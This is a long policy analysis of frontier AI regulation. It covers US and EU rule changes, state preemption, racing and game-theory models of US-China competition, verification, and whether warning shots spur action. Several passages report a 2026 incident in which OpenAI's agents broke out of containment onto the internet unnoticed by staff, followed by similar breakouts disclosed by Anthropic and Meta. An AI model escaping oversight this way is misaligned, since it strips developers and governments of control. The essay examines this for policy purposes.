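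But the function came back as a voluntary one. Biden's order required developers to report, whereas Trump's asks them for access. The gap between the two orders lasted more than 16 months and ended after an alarming model appeared, which nobody could have planned. The centre has also kept its allies in industry, and ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer can easily support a testing body that can't block a release, so the centre's survival is little evidence of whether a body with stronger powers would survive.

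### Europe's delayed deadlines

The European Union changed its AI Act by ordinary legislation, mainly by revising its timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates for the AI Act.

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
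| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | Late 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
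| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably be expected to meet the high-risk rules yet. The technical standards meant to show them how to comply were late, and many member states had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

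Civil society groups replied that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system would go without protection for longer. They also objected that a delay rewards those who failed to prepare, including the governments that had not appointed regulators, and penalises companies that had spent money on compliance.

Both sides had a point about the standards, but a delay has a lasting drawback that is not obvious from the new dates. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities get no permanent exemption. Some systems that private companies introduce during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply.

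The rules on frontier models probably held because they depended less on the unfinished work. Developers already had a Code of Practice to follow, and one European office, rather than 27 sets of national authorities, enforces the rules. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. A policy can therefore weaken without a change of government if the officials who proposed it come under enough pressure over costs.

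### Preemption of state laws

California's and New York's frontier AI laws are at risk of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A preempted law stays on the books, but the state can no longer enforce it.

| Date | Attempt | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband funds | In force, but no court had ruled for the task force |
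| March 2026 | A White House framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not enacted it |
| June 2026 | A House draft with three years of preemption | The FRONTIER Act had replaced its frontier safety provisions |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties in three areas | A sponsor was rewriting it |

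An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but it can't cancel a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument in response to each federal move against state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

Political and legal pressure can still weaken a law without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had decided either case, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had also signed the original law, so Colorado, like Brussels, retreated without a change of leader.

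The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an accompanying document said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which the bill itself did not distinguish from preemption. The document also said that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

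The July bill was narrower, barring states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in frontier risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had considered the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption, but he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Representative Lori Trahan's summary of 19 November went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

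A federal floor is awkward to apply when a state requires faster reports than Congress does but imposes smaller fines, because the judge must decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

Industry's main argument for a single rulebook is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Complying with so many state laws is a real burden for a company selling AI products nationwide. The argument is weaker for frontier safety, because California,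 New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same definitions.

State laws matter as backups because a president who loses interest in AI safety can neglect a federal regulator but can't dismiss California's attorney general. A federal statute that displaced state laws would make safety policy depend more on one administration's willingness to enforce it. The July bill partly addressed this concern by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties. But under the bill, only the commerce secretary could have ordered a developer to suspend a model.

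In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' frontier AI laws, and the pending bills had less than a month left before they lapsed.

### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them, covering taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. He concludes that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and give new groups a reason to defend the change. For example, after airline deregulation began in 1978, Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, new carriers entered, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around the open market. Restoring the former system would have meant undoing that investment.

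A reform can fail when its costs come before its benefits. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and immediately charged them premiums for benefits that came later. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the following year. The IBM Center for The Business of Government uses this case to explain Patashnik's argument.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend that analysts ask before enactment whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support. Patashnik said on Matt Grossmann's Niskanen Center podcast that a policy with scattered benefits and heavy, early losses for a small group is likely to struggle. So this imbalance makes a frontier safety law hard to keep as well as hard to pass, and voters can't see the accidents it prevents, which are its main benefit.

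*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked how long federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 lasted. In Patashnik's summary to Grossmann, a programme in its first ten years has a 4–5% chance each year of being substantially changed or terminated, including about a 1% chance of termination. Over the decade, this amounts to roughly a 34–40% chance of either outcome and about a 10% chance of termination. Programmes are therefore several times as likely to be changed as terminated. About 15% are terminated within 20 years, and those that survive the first decade are much safer afterwards. The study also found that changes in the parties' strength in Congress strongly affected survival.

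A new agency's risk of termination may rise before it falls. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), a study of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, argues that this happens because politicians need time to learn whether an agency is worth keeping. CAISSI, founded in 2023, may not yet have reached the years when termination is most likely.

Patashnik cites Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's finding that a law's chance of repeal rises for about ten years after a president signs it. Their study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, found that partisan factors had the largest effects. A law passed with one party's votes is more likely to be repealed than one with the same total support from both parties.

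These findings come largely from programmes that give people money or services. An AI safety law has no such recipients, so it could fare worse. The findings still suggest that support from both parties is worth concessions on a bill's details, as Trahan and Jay Obernolte also argued when they released the June draft. The July bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A version that only Democrats supported might have stronger provisions but be easier for the next Republican Congress to repeal.

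A law can also create groups with a reason to defend it. The July bill would have required the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, whose income would have depended on the law. Developers that had paid for compliance staff might also oppose a repeal that let new rivals avoid the expense. But evaluators that depend on developers' fees want audits to continue without necessarily wanting them to be strict. For this reason, the bill would have had Congress's auditors report every year on the evaluators' independence.

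### The cost of locking rules in

A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, and because AI changes monthly, a rule may not stay worth keeping. In 1986, when storage was expensive and people seldom kept old messages, Congress let investigators obtain, without a warrant, emails stored for more than 180 days. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill. The 180-day rule is still in the statute, although a federal appeals court found in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant.

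Legislators copied the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order into later AI laws and bills, and it could become as outdated as the 180-day rule.

One remedy is an expiry date, which forces legislators to reconsider the law. But renewal has to pass every veto point that the original law did, and unrelated disputes can block it. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Roll Call reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were among the obstacles to a long-term renewal. Patashnik advised Grossmann to put short time limits on programmes whose strong constituencies will fight for renewal, and to make programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. On that reasoning, a frontier safety law should have a compulsory review after two or three years but stay in force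 if Congress does nothing. A federal law's preemption of state rules is better suited to automatic expiry, since developers would have the motive and the money to campaign for its renewal.

The other remedy is to let officials update definitions. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold and designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The July FRONTIER bill would have let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The official could have exempted companies that posed little risk, but could not have lowered the computing threshold to cover an efficient but dangerous model beneath it.

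An unsympathetic government could also use an update power to weaken a law without repealing it, by raising the threshold until hardly any developer met it. The July bill guarded against this by requiring thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, a standard that a court could enforce. Congress could go further by letting officials widen coverage but not narrow it without its approval. Companies would reasonably object that overreach would then be the hardest mistake to fix, so officials would need to publish their reasons and companies would need a quick way to appeal.

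Individual orders can be temporary even when the power to issue them is permanent. Under the July bill, a provisional order suspending a model would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal requiring a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Because orders would expire by default, no one would have to repeal a mistaken one, but the secretary could also let a justified one lapse by declining to renew it, even if the model remained dangerous.

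## Governments that are themselves racing to build AI

A lasting safety law does little if the government enforcing it wants its developers to go faster. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, and each regards the other as its main rival. The argument that such governments won't restrain their own developers has four steps.

1. AI will largely decide which countries are powerful.
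2. The rival will not stop building it.
3. A country that holds back will therefore lose.
4. So a government that wants to stay powerful will not restrain its own developers.

The argument depends on what officials believe, whether or not they are right.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, countries gained most by spreading a new technology through their whole economy. If AI is similar, a six-month lead in frontier models matters less than whether factories, hospitals and armies can make good use of ordinary ones. People who believe that AI decides national power usually assume that being first matters most. Ding's argument is an objection to that assumption, but a weaker one if AI can automate AI research, because a small lead might then grow.

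Governments have also badly misjudged their rivals' progress. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the American project continued. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, American developers have some time to spare.

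A country that holds back loses the race only if the delay is longer than its lead. A six-month pause might be that long, but reporting an incident hardly delays a training run. Coming second may also be better than coming first with a system that nobody can control.

Governments racing to build AI have their own reasons to restrain developers. The United States blocked foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, and China has binding AI rules while it tries to catch up. From the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks so that nobody could use them without orders. Racing governments tend to favour controls that protect secrets or prevent unauthorised use of weapons over those that slow development.

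### How competing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

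A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so

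disaster risk = 1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin *Δ* over the runner-up matters. The runner-up could overtake only by accepting a safety level *Δ* lower than the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level falls to *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a narrow margin therefore cuts its precautions almost to zero. The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s*, taken over possible winners in the first case and possible margins in the second.

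The table applies the formulas with *µ* = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that it also usually rises with teams' knowledge of capabilities. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. When skill and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than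 private knowledge.

If a government announces that a rival is only weeks behind, it may encourage its own developers to take risks. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single race with one winner and its teams can't bargain or punish each other. But the teams cut safety even though they know exactly how dangerous their own choices are and get nothing from a disaster. Convincing a government that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to make it slow down.

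### When mutual restraint is stable

Suppose two governments each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. For illustration, leading the world in AI is worth 100 to a government, parity is worth 60 and trailing is worth 20. If either country races, there is a probability *p* that someone loses control of an AI system, an outcome worth 0 to both. If both race, each is equally likely to lead or trail.

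| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *p* is 10% | Payoff if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Restrain | 90 | 50 |
| Restrain | Restrain | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Race | 54 | 30 |
| Restrain | Race | 18 | 10 |

When the governments believe that *p* is 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 54, although they would each get 60 if both showed restraint.

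When both governments believe that *p* is 50%, they face a stag hunt. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare. Each government does best by restraining if its rival restrains and by racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is a race, which both would prefer to avoid. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt when *p* passes 40%.

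Even then, a government needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. It must think the probability of that is at least 2(1 − *p*)/(3*p*), which is 67% when *p* is 50%, 29% when *p* is 70% and 7% when *p* is 90%. The higher both governments put *p*, the less they need to trust each other. But both estimates have to be high. If Washington puts *p* at 10% and Beijing puts it at 50%, Washington races, and Beijing then does better by racing too.

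### Regulator, customer and competitor

A government deals with AI companies in three roles. As a regulator, it protects the public from dangerous models. As a customer, it buys models for its offices and armed forces and wants those models to do what it asks. As a competitor, it wants its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones.

These roles conflicted when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose government systems to sabotage. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national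 security.

The Pentagon went ahead with the designation under two laws. In August the federal court in California rejected one version as retaliation, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted that argument. A military has good reason to worry about a tool whose maker could change it or restrict its use during a war. But any company that updates its models has the same ability, and the Pentagon could have addressed the problem by buying from another company.

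The American government, as a customer, has treated a developer's control over its model as a reason to exclude the developer. This is awkward for safety policy because regulators want developers to have that control. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the European Commission can order them to restrict one. The exclusion also gives other companies a financial reason to offer the armed forces fewer safeguards.

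The designation is also a problem for the simple racing argument. A government concerned only with beating China would be unlikely to remove one of its best developers from its military systems. The Pentagon wanted obedience as well as capability, and it could get both from other suppliers.

One remedy is to have separate agencies promote AI and regulate it. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and created a new commission to regulate nuclear plants. CAISI has a similar mix of duties. It tests models for danger, promotes American standards and serves as the AI industry's main contact in government. Splitting these duties would at least show which officials were responsible for saying no, though a president could still overrule them.

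### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow AI development. Koonin (2026) recounts in *Regulating AI Development* that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of EO 14409 because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. That September, on the day he received President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Days later he signed the White House accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes,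 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Bessent argues more specifically that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. A lead could also give American developers time to make their systems safe, but only if they slow down at some point to use it. His argument would be stronger if the administration said how large a lead would be enough.

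Chinese officials talk much more about control. Xi said in Washington that people had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

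An essay in a party journal is better evidence of what Chinese officials may say than of what they will do. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 to send legislators a draft AI law, but they had not received one by the end of 2025. China also has reasons other than safety to favour limits, because a slowdown helps whichever country is behind. It is still competing hard. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as they tried to build their own. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing, and that they expected American restrictions to make China more self-sufficient.

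Each government can therefore find reasons to doubt the other. Americans can dismiss Chinese warnings as a tactic to slow the country that is ahead. Chinese officials can point out that the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two sides discussed AI only lightly, and neither government's account mentioned their technological competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

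The September summit in Washington produced written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text, with "super intelligence" in place of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

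The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is harder to assess because the most important claims about it are not in the official texts.

| Subject | Meeting | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Written accounts from both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | September | Written accounts from both governments |
| Keeping AI under human control | November | China's written account, as Xi's view of what both countries should do |
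| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | Press reports only |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | November | A television interview with Bessent |

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the guardrails without describing them. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to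 use nuclear weapons, both governments put the agreement in writing.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its rules are unclear. Bessent wants either country to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. Public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific, requiring each country to notify the other at once of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

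A government can only use a channel to share what it knows. Washington could not have warned Beijing in early July that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, because OpenAI's own staff had not realised it. The other government also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The American and Chinese leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could fill in some of the missing details.

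### Fear of losing control and the problem of verification

Governments racing to build AI have their own reason to fear losing control of it. Leaders who want AI to increase their power would gain nothing from a system that took that power away. Unlike most industrial accidents, a loss of control could threaten the leaders themselves. According to Koonin's summary of his work, the historian Niall Ferguson considers the dangers serious enough to justify a rapid US–China détente based on AI arms control.

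Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former US energy official, agrees that the problem is serious but thinks a broad treaty would fail, mainly because neither country could verify that the other was keeping its promises. Building nuclear weapons takes large plants and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can find. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but it may still leave traces such as suspicious DNA orders or a vaccination campaign. In Koonin's view AI leaves no such traces, because an AI data centre looks like any other and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build a capable system.

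He adds that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Open societies would visibly comply with a limit on AI, while secretive ones could cheat. AI could also bring better medicine and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and many others would eventually press their governments to abandon the limit.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports his argument. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

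But Koonin overstates how easy it is to hide frontier development. His example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. With 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about one-sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53. Reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. With cooling, they would use about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Larger frontier projects need far more, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. American policy already relies on this bottleneck. In November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including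 chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Koonin's argument is stronger when applied to what happens inside a data centre. A satellite can show that a building uses a lot of power, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Promises about safe conduct are even harder to check. OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents were doing on the company's own network, so a foreign inspector would have little chance of confirming that a rival's models were under human control. Bessent's reported agreement on military AI is also hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may differ from a fully autonomous one by a single software setting.

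Negotiators can respond by limiting an agreement to what they can observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover large data centres and stocks of advanced chips, and leave out safety practices that nobody can check.

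Verification doesn't have to be perfect either. In the payoff table, suppose that a government that secretly races has a probability *v* of being detected early enough for its rival to catch up. If *p* is 10%, cheating yields 90 if undetected and 54 if detected, or 90 − 36*v* on average. This average falls below the 60 from mutual restraint only when *v* exceeds 83%. If *p* is 30%, a 36% chance of detection is enough. Weak verification is therefore a much bigger obstacle when governments are only slightly worried about losing control than when they are seriously worried.

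On current evidence, Koonin is right to be pessimistic about a comprehensive treaty. Trump's public statements suggest he worries more about falling behind China than about losing control of AI, and the two countries have not said how they would verify compliance with any limit. Koonin favours narrower agreements on subjects such as AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems.

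Although he argues against a treaty, he supports domestic oversight. He rejects compulsory approval before release, because he thinks slowing Western developers alone would let others take the lead. But he would require American developers to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. He would also let that body require fixes before a problem became a public crisis. The United States could adopt these measures without China's agreement and without slowing its developers much.

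## Whether a warning shot leads to decisive government action

Many people who doubt that governments will restrain AI developers in advance still expect them to act after a warning shot, an AI-caused event that signals greater danger ahead but leaves time to respond. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best candidate so far, and the months since have been the first real test of that expectation.

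### What a warning shot has to do

The term "warning shot" comes from the naval practice of firing across another ship's bow to make it stop. Writers on AI also used the image of an alarm. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expected nothing comparable for AI.

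By 2020, people on the forum LessWrong were using the term "warning shot", and Daniel Kokotajlo, later the project director of *AI 2040*, had asked there which events might qualify. He defined one as an event that makes many of the relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. Every warning shot persuades people under that definition, so the definition can't be used to test whether warnings work. It is more useful to leave the reaction out of the definition and ask what an event must do to change policy.

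- People have to see it. A company may keep an incident quiet, or the evidence may sit in logs that nobody reads.
- They have to blame AI. Scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with an AI model's help might carry no trace of the model.
- They have to read it as a sign of worse to come. Otherwise they will fix the particular fault and move on.
- Somebody has to have a proposal ready, because officials under pressure rarely have time to invent one.

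The Hugging Face incident met the first two conditions, since both companies publicly attributed the break-in to AI agents. Whether it met the third is disputable because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. An official could see the incident as either a preview of what more capable agents will do or a badly run experiment.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed hundreds of people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why officials take up some problems and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams. In the first, officials notice problems, often because of a crisis. In the second, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. In the third, elections and changes in the national mood alter what politicians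 will support. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. It usually takes a "policy entrepreneur", someone with a favourite proposal, to bring them together.

The opportunity for decisive action after a warning shot passes quickly. Officials may take a small step and feel that they have dealt with the problem, or another crisis may distract them. Proposals usually predate the crisis, so the resulting law tends to be one that somebody had already drafted, whether or not it fits the problem.

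In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The effects of such events vary. Earthquakes helped an organised community of scientists and engineers press for better preparation, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

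The Hugging Face incident was a weak focusing event by these criteria. The public learned of it suddenly, and it suggested that worse could happen, but it harmed only one company and injured nobody. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so it also stopped looking rare. Repeated breakouts could strengthen the case for regulation or make each new one less newsworthy.

### The argument that leaders will protect themselves

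The hopeful argument is that AI, unlike most other dangers, threatens leaders personally. A president can live through an oil spill and may even win re-election after it, but an AI system that escaped human control could kill or depose the president along with everyone else. Leaders who understood this would treat it as they treat a possible war and act before anyone died. On this view, governments have been slow mainly because few politicians were paying attention, and an incident that harms nobody can change that.

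Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. By October, before anyone had built a reactor or a weapon, Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban the weapons.

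Leaders took an abstract danger seriously in this case, but they responded by building the bomb. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each rejected the other's plan for controlling atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later. They first agreed to limit testing in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. The precedent is good evidence that officials can pay attention to a danger before a catastrophe, but it gives little support to the idea that they will then act with restraint.

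Even a fictional disaster may prompt a government to act. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles, though he had many other reasons to sign.

The argument also depends on leaders believing that an AI system could threaten them. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "HOAX" eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

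### Why a near miss can reassure

When a disaster almost happens, people often conclude that their precautions work. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly. NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam broke off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to regard it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, damage from a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* and killed its seven astronauts.

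The same incident can alarm one official and reassure another. Suppose an official thinks a developer's controls are equally likely to be fragile or sound. If they are fragile, the chance of an incident in a given year is 20%, and half of incidents become disasters. If they are sound, the chance is 2%, and a tenth of incidents become disasters. Then an incident occurs and does no serious harm. The probability of a harmless incident that year was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 with fragile controls and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 with sound ones, so the official should now be 0.10/0.118, or about 85%, confident that the controls are fragile.

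An official who notices only that the year passed without a disaster compares 0.90 with 0.998 instead, and becomes slightly more confident, at 53%, that the controls are sound. The numbers are invented, but the two officials' conclusions differ only because this one did not count the incident.

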